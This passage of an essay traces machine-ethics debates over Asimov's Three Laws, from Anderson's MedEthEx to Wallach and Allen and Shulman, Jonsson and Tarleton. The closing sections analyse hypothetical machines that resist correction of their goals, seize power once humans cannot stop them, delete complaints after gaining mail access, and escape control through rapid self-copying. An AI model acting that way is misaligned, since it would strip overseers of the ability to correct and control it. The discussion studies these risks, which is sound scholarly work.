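Andrew is weak only on emotionality, which Anderson gave little weight. In the story, most legislators refuse to accept Andrew because of what a congresswoman calls their "emotional antipathies", which no argument can change. Anderson saw no reason why a machine without emotions could not take people's suffering into account.

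All this evidence comes from an author who could simply write that Andrew enjoyed his work. A real robot might say it enjoyed its work only because somebody programmed it to. Little Miss answers this doubt by telling her father that she does not know what he feels inside either, and that if someone reacts as she does, she cannot ask for more. Her answer works well for people, who have similar bodies and brains and so probably similar feelings, but it is less convincing for a machine whose makers may have copied only the reactions. Anderson accepted that all the tests would be hard to apply to a real machine. This half of her argument therefore shows that the Laws would be wrong for a being like Andrew, but not that anyone will ever build one.

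### If it has none

Anderson then supposed that the machine has no moral standing at all. Kant believed this of animals but still thought people should not be cruel to them. In his view, a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does not wrong the dog, but "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". People's duties about animals are therefore really duties to other people. Anderson applied this to the bullies, who could abuse Andrew because the Laws left him helpless. When a rescuer appeared, they immediately turned on him, asking, "What are you going to do, pudgy?"

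The argument depends on the premise, unstated by Kant but spelled out by Anderson, that the mistreated thing must resemble a human being in how it looks or functions. Kant compared the dog's long service to a human servant's, and thought that a master who looks after the old dog is practising for his duties to people. A man who kicks a broken washing machine raises no worry about how he will treat people, because the machine doesn't resemble one. Anderson expected the premise to hold for the machines in question, since a goal of AI is to reproduce intelligent human behaviour.

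Whether cruelty to robots spreads to people is an empirical question that a scene from a story can't settle. The bullies were bullies before they met Andrew, so mistreating him may not be what made them rude to his rescuer.

The Laws also bind only robots. In a note to the 2008 version, Anderson conceded that, strictly speaking, they give humans neither permissions nor obligations. She still thought it natural to read them as allowing a permissive attitude when no other rules cover the treatment of robots. But a country could make abusing robots a crime, which would reduce Kant's worry without changing the Laws.

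A narrower change would let Andrew refuse an order to destroy himself on a stranger's whim and leave the rest of the Laws intact. He would then have walked away from the bullies. He would still have had to obey every other order, so this change would address the abuse but not the slavery.

Anderson wrote little in either half of her argument about whether the Laws would protect people. In the scene with the bullies the Laws work as intended, since the robot obeys and no human gets hurt. A reader who cared only about human safety could accept everything she wrote about Andrew and still install the Laws. Kant's argument does concern harm to humans, but only the harm that people do to each other after mistreating robots. Anderson did not ask whether a machine could work out what "harm" means, or what a very capable one might do to get round the rule against it.

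### Duties that can outweigh one another

Anderson took her alternative from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that people have several basic duties, none of them absolute. Each is a *prima facie* duty, something a person ought to do unless a stronger duty conflicts with it on that occasion. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson write that people should generally keep their promises, for example, but should break a trivial one if doing so would prevent a lot of harm.

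The Three Laws fix the order of priority in advance, whereas Ross left it to be decided case by case. He gave no procedure for deciding, and a program needs one. Anderson proposed that a machine could learn a procedure from the judgements of ethicists. They would say what is right in cases where the answer is clear, and a program would look for a general rule that fits their answers.

She also wanted machines to give people moral advice before any machine acted on its own. An adviser can work on one kind of decision for one group of users, who can supply the facts it needs. People would probably accept it more readily than a machine that made moral decisions for them, and it can return a question to its users when the experts disagree. Her main reason was that the makers of a machine that acts on moral principles must first decide whether it has moral standing, because that determines whether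 it should count itself among those affected. They can leave that question open if the machine only advises people on how to treat each other.

She built the adviser, MedEthEx, with Michael Anderson and the computer scientist Chris Armen. It dealt with a common problem in medicine. When a competent adult patient refuses the treatment a health care worker has recommended, should the worker try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision? Three duties bear on the choice: respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and doing good (beneficence). Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview with the Andersons, that the system scores each duty from −2, a serious violation, to +2, the fullest satisfaction, with 0 for a duty that is not involved.

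Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear of medicines, and he will probably die without it. The following scores for this case are invented but plausible.

| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 |

Accepting the refusal scores +1 rather than +2 for autonomy because the fear makes the decision not fully the patient's own. Under the rule that MedEthEx learned, the worker should challenge a decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or seriously violate beneficence. This refusal meets both conditions, so she should try again.

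Suppose the patient refuses because of a lifelong religious belief. The autonomy scores become −2 and +2, and under the rule she should accept his decision even though he will probably die. Adding up the scores would give the opposite answer, because trying again totals +2 and accepting totals −2. If instead the patient refuses only out of fear and the drug would only shorten a mild illness, accepting scores 0 on nonmaleficence and −1 on beneficence, and she should again accept. A small harm justifies a challenge but the loss of a small benefit does not, which agrees with Ross's view that the duty not to harm is weightier than the duty of beneficence.

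Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) reported in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* that dilemmas of this type allow eighteen combinations of the three duties. This fits a count in which a refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and accepting it violates each of the other two duties seriously, slightly or not at all (2 × 3 × 3 = 18). On that count, the rule recommends challenging the refusal in seven combinations and accepting it in eleven. Anderson and colleagues needed only four training cases to produce a rule that covered the other fourteen.

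By contrast, a robot nurse bound by the Three Laws would have to make sure the patient took the antibiotic, whatever his reasons for refusing. The First Law forbids it to let him come to harm through inaction, and his refusal is at most an order, which ranks lower. The robot would therefore give his autonomy no weight against his health. This objection concerns how the Laws treat people, and it is stronger than any drawn from the scene with the bullies.

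MedEthEx avoids the problem, but only after a person has done much of the moral thinking, such as deciding that a fear makes a refusal less than fully autonomous or that a certain risk counts as −2 rather than −1. The old difficulty over the word "harm" becomes a difficulty over which number to enter. The learned rule also gives a fully autonomous refusal priority over everything else, including death. This looks much like the kind of absolute duty Ross wanted to avoid, although the priority holds only within one type of dilemma. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a robot carer needs just one duty, to satisfice expected welfare. That means choosing an action expected to do enough good, even if another might do more.

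By 2010 the Andersons had put a similar rule into Nao, a small humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. A doctor tells it how much harm or lost benefit a missed dose could cause, and how soon. The scores change over time, and the robot issues a reminder once its rule favours one. It e-mails the doctor only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. The Andersons also described a fuller version, EthEl, which has a duty to maintain itself. When its batteries run low and nobody needs anything, that duty outweighs the others and it goes to recharge. If a resident is in distress, the duty to prevent harm takes over. Asimov had used a similar balance in "Runaround", where Speedy's self-protection could offset a casual order.

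### Robots that want to serve

Anderson called the Laws slavery because Andrew did not want to live under them. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) asked about robots that do want to serve. He noted that the Three Laws "simply assume" that intelligent robots should be programmed as servants, and that everything he had found on the question treated such servitude as a new form of slavery. He disagreed because he thought slavery means being forced to work against one's will, and engineers might design a robot from the start so that it longs to do laundry.

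Petersen compared a robot built to love laundry to a retriever, a dog that people have bred to love fetching. Throwing a stick for a retriever is not cruel, though refusing to throw one might be, and he saw no reason why this should change if the dog were far more intelligent. Humans find laundry dull because evolution did not give them a taste for it, but they do like drinking "dried leaves boiled in water", which a robot might find just as odd. He granted that intelligent robots would be people who deserve respect. If a robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, forcing it to keep doing laundry would be slavery.

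On that view Andrew is a slave, because he tells the court he wants freedom and the Laws still bind him. Petersen's defence therefore covers robots that serve because they want to, but does not support a rule that compels obedience whatever the robot wants. In a later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, he imagined robots whose greatest pleasure is making other people happy. He wrote that they would act much as if they followed the Three Laws, except that they would also help other robots. Yudkowsky had also preferred a machine with good aims to a restrained one, but because he thought the restraint would fail.

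Petersen also replied to Kant's argument. Letting a robot do what it loves is not cruel, he argued, so it should not harden anybody. A laundry robot will probably look more like a large bin than a person, which weakens the resemblance that the argument depends on. And people can learn that tastes differ, just as they know that not everyone likes haggis. This is a reasonable reply to the worry about service, but it does not answer Kant's argument against what the bullies wanted to do to Andrew, which was to take him apart for fun.

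In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) avoided the question of the robot's wishes. She explained that her title meant robots should be "servants you own", and held that a robot can be a servant without being a person. If engineers build only robots of that kind, the charge of slavery no longer applies, and only Kant's argument about abuse remains of Anderson's case.

Other writers think that a willing servant is wronged even if it is happy. In 2006, Mark Walker imagined a robot nanny whose highest goal is to look after one family's children. He called it a "happy slave" because its makers had robbed it of the chance to choose its own plan of life. Petersen replied that nobody chooses their basic desires. If humans evolved a passion for helping others, he argued, they would be as free as anyone else, and a molecule-for-molecule copy made in a factory would surely be just as free. To the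 complaint that a life of laundry is a poor one, he answered that the laundry robot could not have had a better life, because a robot with other desires would have been a different robot.

The fullest reply to Petersen is Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*. Bales took the hardest case for his own view, in which AI servants are happy, come into existence with the desire to serve, never do anything immoral and may leave whenever they like. He argued that creating them would still impair their autonomy, for two reasons. The first is that all their desires depend on someone else's. Such a servant cooks because someone wants to eat, and cleans because someone wants a clean room. Bales compared it to the wife in an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband likes and invites the guests he wants to see, but even she has some wishes that are independent of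 his.

His other reason concerns why robots want to do the work. A robot that loves laundry for its own sake escapes the comparison with the wife, but somebody gave it that love in order to get the laundry done. Bales did not think that an outside cause is enough to make a desire unfree, and he doubted that his own autonomy would suffer if a god had designed him. He thought the problem arises when the maker marks the new being out as a tool. This conflicts with Petersen's argument about the identical copy. Bales assumed that autonomy depends partly on a being's history and its relations with others, so two beings could be identical in every molecule and only one be free. He supported this with a story in which a dean hypnotises a relaxed student into becoming the psychological twin of a hard-working one. Most people would say that only the student who was hard-working all along is autonomous.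 But the dean overrode desires that the relaxed student already had, and a new robot has none to override, so the example does not fully support Bales's conclusion about robots.

His point about the content of desires applies more directly to the Laws. The Second Law ties a robot's conduct to whatever the nearest person wants, and this would still be true if the robot sincerely wanted to obey. Bales claimed only that impaired autonomy counts against creating willing servants, so other considerations could outweigh it. Petersen, who had defended creating such servants, ended his chapter by admitting that he sometimes could not shake the feeling that something about them was "ethically fishy".

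### From slavery to ranking

Anderson published her argument three times. The 2008 version, in the journal *AI & Society*, has almost the same abstract as the 2005 paper, but she is more cautious in its notes. In one she says that she does not necessarily agree with Kant that animals and robots like Andrew lack rights. In 2011 she published the argument again as *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics*, a chapter in the Cambridge collection. The chapter's summary again opens with Asimov's rejection of his own Laws and Andrew's slavery. Its references no longer include Ross or MedEthEx, which suggests that she cut the material on duties and the adviser. The same volume has another chapter, by both Andersons, on prima facie duties.

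By the 2021 interview her emphasis had changed. Asked what was wrong with the Laws, she mentioned the ambiguities and inconsistencies that Clarke had found, and the danger that people who abuse humanlike robots will find it easier to abuse humans. "Most significantly", she said, the Laws rank duties in a fixed order, but any duty should be able to give way to a stronger one. It was Michael Anderson who brought up their "slave-like obedience", last in a list that also included poor specification and missing duties.

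In 2005 Susan Anderson called it essential to determine the status of any machine that itself follows moral principles. In 2021 she said that a machine's own status was not important for deciding how it should treat others. She now named sentience as the quality that gives a being moral standing, but still held that people should treat a machine that resembles them as if it had moral standing. Until machines show that they are full moral agents, she saw no need to worry about respecting their autonomy and thought it perfectly appropriate to design them to respect the rights of the people they serve. Michael Anderson added that a robot has a duty to maintain itself so that it can keep fulfilling its duties to its user, not because of its moral status.

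## Wallach and Allen's treatment of the Laws as one design option, 2008–2009

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen also found the Three Laws inadequate, but they treated them as one of several ways to design a machine and asked how well it would work. Wallach worked at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Allen taught history and philosophy of science at Indiana University. Their book *Moral Machines*, which Oxford University Press published in late 2008, introduced machine ethics to general readers. Wallach later called it "an early attempt to map" the new field.

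Wallach and Allen set a low bar for success. Rules that fall far short of a complete morality might still improve a machine that has none. In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Allen said that most of the machines then making harmful decisions had no means of taking the harm into account, and he wanted to know how to improve them. *Every library should have this book* (2008), a *Library Journal* notice that the two reposted on their blog, gives the examples of programs that block credit cards or play a part in blackouts, and machines that drive subway trains.

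Wallach and Allen used the term "operational morality" for the simplest case, in which a machine meets so few situations and has so few options that its designers can decide in advance what it should do. An airport train that will not move while its doors are open is an example. In "functional morality", the machine itself detects what matters morally in a situation and chooses accordingly. Allen said the boundary between the two is gradual. Wallach and Allen counted machines like the train as the lowest level of machine ethics, but Anderson had excluded them from the field because their designers do the ethical thinking.

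### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

*Moral Machines* sorts designs into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, as *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) had already done. Beavers (2009) reports in his review of the book that top-down designers work out what a chosen ethical theory would require of a computer and write the software accordingly. The Three Laws belong in this category, as do the Ten Commandments, utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

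In a December 2006 lecture, Wallach (2007) had divided top-down theories into utilitarian ones and those based on duties or rules, such as the Ten Commandments and Asimov's Laws. Rules notoriously conflict, so some philosophers have tried to derive them all from a single principle. The best-known attempt is Kant's categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow.

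Wallach said that all these theories suffer from versions of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts bear on a decision without checking every one. A utilitarian machine would need to know how its actions affect the world and how people will react. Allen spoke of a "computational black hole", in which a machine can never gather and process all the information its rules call for. The First Law's clause about inaction easily creates one. Taken literally, it requires a robot mopping a floor to consider every person anywhere whom it could be saving instead. A strict utilitarian robot would have to do the same, so the problem is not unique to Asimov's Laws.

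Top-down design also has advantages. Allen pointed out that it makes a machine's ethical commitments explicit, and that people can use the rules to explain a decision afterwards. *A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* likewise defends it on the ground that people can easily predict and inspect what such machines do. Powell relies on this to diagnose Speedy in "Runaround", which would have been much harder if the robot had learned its behavior from examples.

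Bottom-up designers might reward a machine for good actions, or take it through stages of moral development like a child's. Allen thought that such systems respond better to new situations and can manage with limited information. Once they become complex, though, people often cannot tell why they did something. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach wrote that existing programs could not learn even the way very young children do. In one of the few experiments, Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor trained a small neural network to judge sentences such as "Jack kills Jill; many innocents are saved". The results were mixed, and Wallach concluded that such a network would probably need moral principles as well.

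Wallach and Allen therefore recommended a hybrid of the two, modelled on virtue ethics. Aristotle held that people become good by practising until good conduct is a habit, and that they also reflect on what they do. In Allen's version, training gives a robot a layer of quick, generally sound reactions. The robot later checks the results against principles. If something went wrong, it retrains its reactions or revises the principles.

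He used borrowing tools as an example. Programmers can't simply give a robot the rule "never borrow a tool without asking", because borrowing without asking is sometimes right, and perhaps even obligatory. Suppose a robot takes a neighbour's ladder to reach a child on a roof. Its training has made it reluctant to take other people's things but also quick to help a child in danger, and here the child matters more. If it learns the next day that the neighbour missed a day's work without the ladder, it might conclude that it should have returned the ladder straight away. A rule about property helps the robot review its actions afterwards, even though it would have been a bad rule to obey during the rescue.

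Allen said the same about "never violate a direct order from a human being", which is close to the Second Law. He did not claim that anyone could build the whole system yet. He called a machine that reforms its own principles "a very hard problem" and said this might be where the project becomes science fiction.

### Two orders, one rule and a surgeon

Wallach and Allen most often used conflicting orders as their example against the Laws. The Second Law does not specify whom a robot should obey when two people want opposite things, as Clarke had shown in more detail. This gap is fairly easy to close for a machine with one job. A hospital can program its delivery robot to obey nurses before visitors. It is much harder to rank everyone a general-purpose household robot might meet.

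Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, credit Wallach and Allen with a version of the deadlock within a single Law, in which a machine must never harm humans but every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. Wallach's article opens with such a situation. A train is heading for five workers, and a signalman can divert it to a track where it will kill one. If a computer bound by the First Law controlled the switch, it would injure one person by diverting the train and let five come to harm by doing nothing. The Law forbids both and does not rank them.

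Wallach reported that most people would divert a train to save five people, even if it killed one, but only a few would push a large man off a bridge to stop the train and save the same five. Counting lives would settle both cases, but it would not match what most people think. Gilbey (2009), in his review of *Moral Machines* for *Times Higher Education*, wondered what the machine should do if the one person were a child who had strayed on to the track.

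Wallach then put a robot on the bridge beside the large man and noted that the robot might jump in front of the train itself. The Three Laws handle this version well. If the robot is heavy enough to stop the train, it must jump, because the First Law requires it to save the five and forbids it to push the man, and its own survival ranks last. The case may be harder for people, who do not usually think that morality requires them to die for strangers.

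In *6 Ways to Build Robots that Will Not Harm Humans* (2008), a list on their blog, Wallach and Allen asked how a robot would know that a surgeon holding a knife over a patient was not about to harm the patient. They did not pursue the question, but it is the best example of how much knowledge the Laws take for granted.

If a hospital robot counts every cut as harm, the First Law obliges it to stop a surgeon from operating. To let her operate, the robot has to know that a cut can be a treatment, and it needs enough medical knowledge to compare the patient's prospects with and without the operation. Suppose, using invented figures, that the patient's appendix has burst, and that 1 in 100 such patients die with the operation and 50 in 100 die without it. If the robot stopped 100 of these operations, about 50 patients would die instead of one. To make this comparison, the robot must take "harm"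 to mean leaving the patient worse off than he would otherwise have been, and the Law's wording doesn't specify that meaning.

The robot must also recognise that the person with the knife is a surgeon. It could look for a gown, an operating theatre and an anaesthetist, but these would also be present if she had the wrong patient. It therefore needs to know who the patient is, which operation he is due to have and whether he agreed to it.

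A programmer might hope to avoid all this by adding an exception to the First Law, under which a surgeon's cut in an operating theatre does not count as harm. Four scenes show how this exception would work in practice.

| Scene | What the robot should do | What it does under the exception |
|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes a burst appendix | Leave her alone | Leaves her alone |
| A surgeon begins to operate on the wrong patient | Stop her | Leaves her alone |
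| A passer-by cuts open a choking diner's windpipe so that he can breathe | Leave him alone | Stops him |
| An attacker stabs someone in the street | Stop him | Stops him |

The exception fails in two of the four. The programmer could add further conditions, but the robot would have to be able to check each one quickly, because the victim in the street could die while it waited to be sure. Wallach wrote in 2008 that a robot applying the Laws would need to know both the exceptions to them and what motivates people. Motives matter here because the surgeon and the attacker may make much the same movement with different intentions.

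A simpler solution is for the hospital to tell its robot never to touch anyone holding a surgical instrument, and to leave staff to catch mistakes. The robot would then correctly allow the operation on the burst appendix without understanding surgery. It would not stop an operation on the wrong patient, but neither would any other equipment in the room. This is probably a good rule for that robot, though it contradicts the First Law's demand that a robot prevent harm.

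### A "moderate" prospect

The list of October 2008 estimates how likely each of six strategies is to succeed in keeping robots from harming people.

| Strategy | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keep robots out of situations where nobody can predict the results of their actions | Extremely low | Engineers already build systems that they cannot always predict, and customers want more |
| Keep dangerous weapons away from them | Too late | Cruise missiles and Predator drones already exist |
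| Program them with rules such as the Ten Commandments or Asimov's Laws | Moderate | Rules conflict and take knowledge to apply, but work in very limited contexts |
| Program them with one principle, such as the greatest good for the greatest number | Moderate | Every such principle is open to dispute, and applying it takes much knowledge and computing power |
| Educate them like children | Promising | They could become sensitive to right and wrong, after a few technological breakthroughs |
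| Give them empathy, emotions and the ability to read social cues | None given | These would help with rules, principles and education, but are not enough alone |

When discussing weapons, Wallach and Allen mention a semi-autonomous cannon that killed nine South African soldiers and wounded fourteen in October 2007. They argue against the single principle with the example of a doctor who could save five patients by taking the organs of one healthy person in the waiting room. Hardly anyone thinks the doctor should do this, although it would save more lives.

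Wallach and Allen rated rules as highly as utilitarianism and the Golden Rule, which philosophers have defended for centuries, and higher than either of the strategies that simply keep robots away from danger. Their verdict on the Laws is therefore milder than their remark that Asimov's stories "demonstrate quite clearly the limits of any rule-based morality", which sounds close to Clarke's conclusion that rules cannot reliably constrain robots. They expected computer scientists to concentrate for the next five to ten years on machines for relatively limited settings, such as finance, medicine and service in the home. Developers could try different approaches in each setting and later combine the ones that worked. If rules work in limited contexts, they would be useful for many of these machines.

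The ratings are Wallach and Allen's own judgement, and they cite no trials to support them. "Promising" is also generous for an approach that depended on breakthroughs nobody had made. They endorse rules in general for limited contexts, but the Three Laws were meant for robots that can go anywhere and talk to anyone. A designer with a narrower machine would do better to write narrower rules, as in the operating theatre. Judged by the list, the Laws are a fair example of a useful technique but a poor choice of rules.

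### More philosophy than engineering

The fullest criticism of the book appeared in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer praised its general framework but thought that the chapter on top-down morality "owes more to philosophy than engineering". In that chapter, Wallach and Allen argue that no one can turn utilitarianism or Kant's ethics into a working program, and they conclude that top-down theorising is "computationally unworkable for real-time decisions". The reviewer replied that an engineer would have looked for a rule that does work. The most concrete rules in the chapter are Asimov's, which he had designed "to generate stories, not moral decisions". The reviewer thought the Laws a good example of how a framework can shape later work just by being prominent.

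The review offers a better example, a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya. They started from judgements about runaway trains that people in many populations share, and found that these fit the principle of double effect, which can permit causing a death as a side effect of saving more people, but not as the means of saving them. If the train changes tracks, the five survive whether or not anyone is standing on the other track, so the lone worker's death is a side effect. The large man on the bridge has to be hit for the five to survive, so his death is the means. The program therefore gives the same answers as most people in both cases, and can show its reasons.

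This is good evidence that a stated rule can succeed where the First Law deadlocks, but weaker evidence that top-down design will work in general. A logic program must be given a description of the scene to reason from, so the principle of double effect is little help to a robot that cannot tell an operation from a stabbing.

Wallach and Allen did discuss engineering elsewhere in the book. According to Beavers, three later chapters survey attempts to put morality into machines, and one of them looks closely at LIDA, a software model of human perception, feeling and decision-making. Beavers also objected to this emphasis, because a special-purpose robot may not need anything like a human mind. He preferred the work of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wanted to build military robots around the agreed rules of war. Wallach and Allen write that there is "nothing wrong" with Arkin's method as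 engineering, but they take a different approach. In the interview, Allen explained that Arkin could treat his rules as known and fixed because he considered only well-defined battlefields and identifiable enemies. By that account, Arkin's robots are another case of rules working in a very limited context.

The review also faults Wallach and Allen for assuming that machines must act without human supervision. Lifts carry people safely without any moral reasoning, since a shaft keeps everyone else out of the way. Wallach and Allen gave this kind of solution their lowest rating as a policy for "all computers and robots", but it can still be the best choice for a particular machine. An engineer would probably ask whether a barrier could keep people out of a robot's way before asking which ethical theory the robot should follow.

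### Complacency about superhuman AI

In a review on his blog, Peter McCluskey (2009) called *Moral Machines* a mostly accurate survey, but "complacent about the risks of superhuman AI". He complained that Wallach and Allen thought too much in terms of minds like ours. They mention an argument that any AI would value humans because the diversity of our ideas would help it find new ones. McCluskey asked what would stop such an AI from altering people's minds to make them more diverse.

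He also found their treatment of Friendly AI "a bit confused". They wondered whether its advocates wanted to calm fears about AI, but he had seen those advocates consistently try to alarm AI researchers. The Singularity Institute named its 2004 public campaign *3 Laws Unsafe*, which suggests he was right.

Wallach and Allen's main answer was that superhuman machines were a long way off. In their list of strategies, they wrote that engineers were "far from being able to build robots that rival human intelligence", and that nobody could know whether it was possible. Allen was slightly less dismissive in the interview. He doubted predictions of a rapid take-off within 25 to 30 years, but said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren did not live among robots that could do anything a person can. He still preferred to concentrate on the next decade or so, when banks,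 hospitals and armies would be using machines with no moral abilities.

Distance in time is a reason to work on other things first, but it does not show that the danger is small. Wallach addressed the danger briefly in his 2009 article, writing that future robots "might want to override restraints" and that moral tendencies should therefore be part of a complex system's foundations instead of "add-ons or secondary features". In 2008, he had suggested that advanced systems would need something like a virtuous character that they could not dismantle and would not consider dismantling. Yudkowsky and colleagues made much the same point in 2010 when they warned against adding a conscience module to a machine with arbitrary goals. Wallach did not explain how to build a virtuous character, and he and Allen responded directly to the Friendly AI writers only in later work.

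## Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton on what machine ethics took for granted, 2009

In October 2009 Carl Shulman, Henrik Jonsson and Nick Tarleton, visiting fellows of the Singularity Institute, brought the institute's worries about superintelligence to a conference on computing and philosophy at the University of Tokyo, where they contributed two short papers. According to IACAP's *AP-CAP 2009* (2009), the conference was open to philosophers, computer scientists, roboticists and media artists, and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro was one of the keynote speakers.

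In *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) argued that machine ethicists were relying on assumptions that suited near-future robots but might not hold for machines at least as intelligent as people. Their three-page proceedings paper uses the field's own vocabulary, and they end it by asking machine ethicists to study the problem in more depth.

### A verdict already agreed

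Five years after the Institute's public campaign against the Three Laws, its fellows Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton discussed the Laws in only half a sentence. They called the Laws "widely recognized to be an insufficient basis for machine ethics", attributed this judgment to machine ethicists, and added that researchers agreed on little about what to use instead. Their references include neither Yudkowsky's 2001 document nor the 2004 campaign.

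They cited two works for it. One is the Andersons' 2007 report on the 2005 machine ethics symposium, which draws on Susan Leigh Anderson's paper for that meeting. A note in the report says Asimov used "The Bicentennial Man" to present his view of how people should treat intelligent robots and how the robots should act. So the objection behind this citation, that the Laws would wrong a robot like Andrew, is mainly hers.

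The other is Weng, Chen and Sun's *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), an article on robot safety and law from a research centre in Taiwan. Officials in Japan and South Korea expected people to be living alongside robots by 2030. Industrial robots are heavily regulated and work apart from people, but the new robots would have to cope with untidy surroundings and help with daily tasks. Weng and colleagues doubted that the Laws could be the foundation for keeping such robots safe.

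Anderson rejects the Laws for the robot's sake, while Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton reject them for the sake of the people around it. Neither objection depends on the machine being superintelligent. Someone could accept Anderson's whole argument and still believe that a well-chosen rule would control a machine of any ability. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton argue against that belief in the rest of their paper.

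### Rules and outcomes

Their main distinction comes from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). A situation-action machine follows rules for responding to particular stimuli. A choice machine assigns values to outcomes, predicts the outcome of each available action, and picks the action with the highest expected value. Shulman and colleagues thought that rules could produce sophisticated behaviour, but that a machine with only rules would be rigid and would handle new situations badly.

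The Laws can illustrate the difference, although Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton did not use them this way. Suppose a programmer wants a kitchen robot to follow the Laws and gives it two rules: pour water on anything that is burning, and carry out any order a person gives. A pan of oil catches fire and the owner shouts at the robot to throw water on it. Both rules call for water, so the robot throws it, and the burning oil erupts. The programmer wanted to prevent burns, but the robot has no representation of a burn that it could check its rules against.

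A choice machine would need values instead. These could be −100 for a burn to a person, −1 for disobeying an order and −0.1 for damage to the robot, which roughly follows the order of the Laws. The robot would then compare its options as follows (the chances of a burn are invented).

| Action | Chance of a burn | Burns | Disobedience | Damage to robot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw water | 60% | −60 | 0 | −0.1 | −60.1 |
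| Put a lid on the pan | 2% | −2 | −1 | −0.1 | −3.1 |
| Do nothing | 20% | −20 | −1 | 0 | −21 |

The choice machine reaches for the lid, though nobody gave it a rule about oil. It can do this only because it knows how burning oil behaves. If it believed water was safe, it would throw the water too.

The values also depart from the Laws. If an order carried a 0.5% chance of burning somebody, obeying would lose 0.5 in expected value and refusing would lose 1, so the robot would obey, which the First Law does not allow. But a robot that kept the strict ranking would refuse any order that carried even the smallest chance of a burn, including every order to cook. Anyone who turns the Laws into values has to decide how much risk an order justifies, which is one of the gaps Clarke found in the stories.

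Asimov's robots fall between the two types. The First Law's clause about inaction requires a robot to predict what will happen to people, while the Second Law mostly requires it to respond to orders. Shulman and colleagues allowed for such mixtures, in which some of a machine's goals are explicit and others are only implied by its rules.

### Four assumptions

A machine near the rule-following end can be safe partly because of its surroundings. A robot mower doesn't need to be designed with the neighbours in mind if a fence keeps it in the garden. Shulman and colleagues argued that much of machine ethics tacitly relied on fixed circumstances like this. They listed four and named the design problem that arises when each no longer holds.

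Machine ethicists assumed that people design the machine and that it cannot alter its own architecture. If it can, its goals must be "reflectively consistent", meaning that the machine must not want to replace them. Gandhi refusing the pill, in the Institute's 2010 statement, is an example. A bare rule gives a machine no reason to keep the rule when it rewrites its program. Reflectively consistent goals can still be bad, and a machine that does not want its goals changed has a reason to stop its makers from changing them, so a mistake in the original goals could become permanent. Anderson and Anderson reported in *AI Magazine* in 2007 that Marcello Guarini, who had trained the small neural network to judge killings, thought a machine unable to question its first instructions would need a morally perfect designer. The fellows did not explain how a machine could keep its goals and still accept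 correction.

They also thought machine ethicists were counting on humans to remain more powerful than machines, so that people could give machines a reason to cooperate. Suppose a machine gets 10 units of whatever it values by cooperating, 30 by seizing what it wants, and nothing if people stop it. Seizing is worth 3 on average if people stop it nine times out of ten, so the machine does better to cooperate, but 24 if they stop it only two times in ten. Cooperating is no longer the better choice once people's chance of stopping the machine drops below two in three. Shulman and colleagues concluded that a machine that could get its way by force would have to want the same outcomes as humanity for their own sake.

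This is the only one of the four for which they cited nobody, and it does not describe the machine ethics of the period very well. MedEthEx's respect for a patient's autonomy did not depend on bribes or threats. Neither did the obedience of Asimov's robots, since they are often stronger than the people they obey and rank their own survival last.

Engineers usually test a machine in conditions close to those in which it will work, and Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton found that an article by Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit assumed such conditions. The assumption fails if the machine keeps becoming more capable, because its knowledge, surroundings and incentives change along with its abilities. Goals that led to harmless behaviour at one stage may lead to catastrophe at a later one. For example, an office system may have the goal of reducing the number of complaints. During testing it can only repair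 faults, so it does. Later someone gives it access to the mail server, and it deletes complaints because that is quicker. Its goal has not changed and it never deceived anybody, but the tests could not have revealed the problem because the system could not yet delete anything.

The remaining assumption, which they traced to the same article, is that development will be gradual, with many rounds of correction under human supervision. They countered with the intelligence explosion and added that anyone with enough hardware can copy software, so one superintelligent machine could soon become billions. If a field had 10,000 researchers and somebody ran a million copies of a program that could do their work, the research workforce would grow about a hundredfold in the time it took to copy the files. Each advance would then make all the copies better researchers. The machine might pass beyond human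 control between one round of correction and the next, and could then act on whatever goals it had at that moment.

This last assumption matters most. If machines improve slowly, people can retest them at each stage, notice when one starts to resist changes, and stay in control while they fix it. The fellows cited other authors who thought the chance of superintelligence within a few decades was high enough to take seriously, and argued that with consequences this large even a low probability would justify early research. They did not argue that an explosion was likely. Since the need might arise suddenly, the work would have to be done before anyone knew when it was required. That is a good reason for some people to study the problem, but it gives a designer of hospital robots little reason to change her methods. The fellows accepted that the field's assumptions "reflect the near-term future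 well".

They thought a machine would have to be close to a choice machine, with values that "fully reflect those of humanity", to overcome all four problems. They wrote that a choice machine can "easily" select appropriate actions in unexpected circumstances, but this is true only if its values are right for those circumstances too. The kitchen robot weighs only burns, orders and its own condition. If it became powerful enough, it could improve its score by keeping everyone out of the kitchen permanently. The robot with two rules would never do that, because neither rule mentions it. Choosing actions by their outcomes instead of by rules removes the rigidity but makes an omission in the machine's values far more dangerous.

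### What machine ethicists wanted

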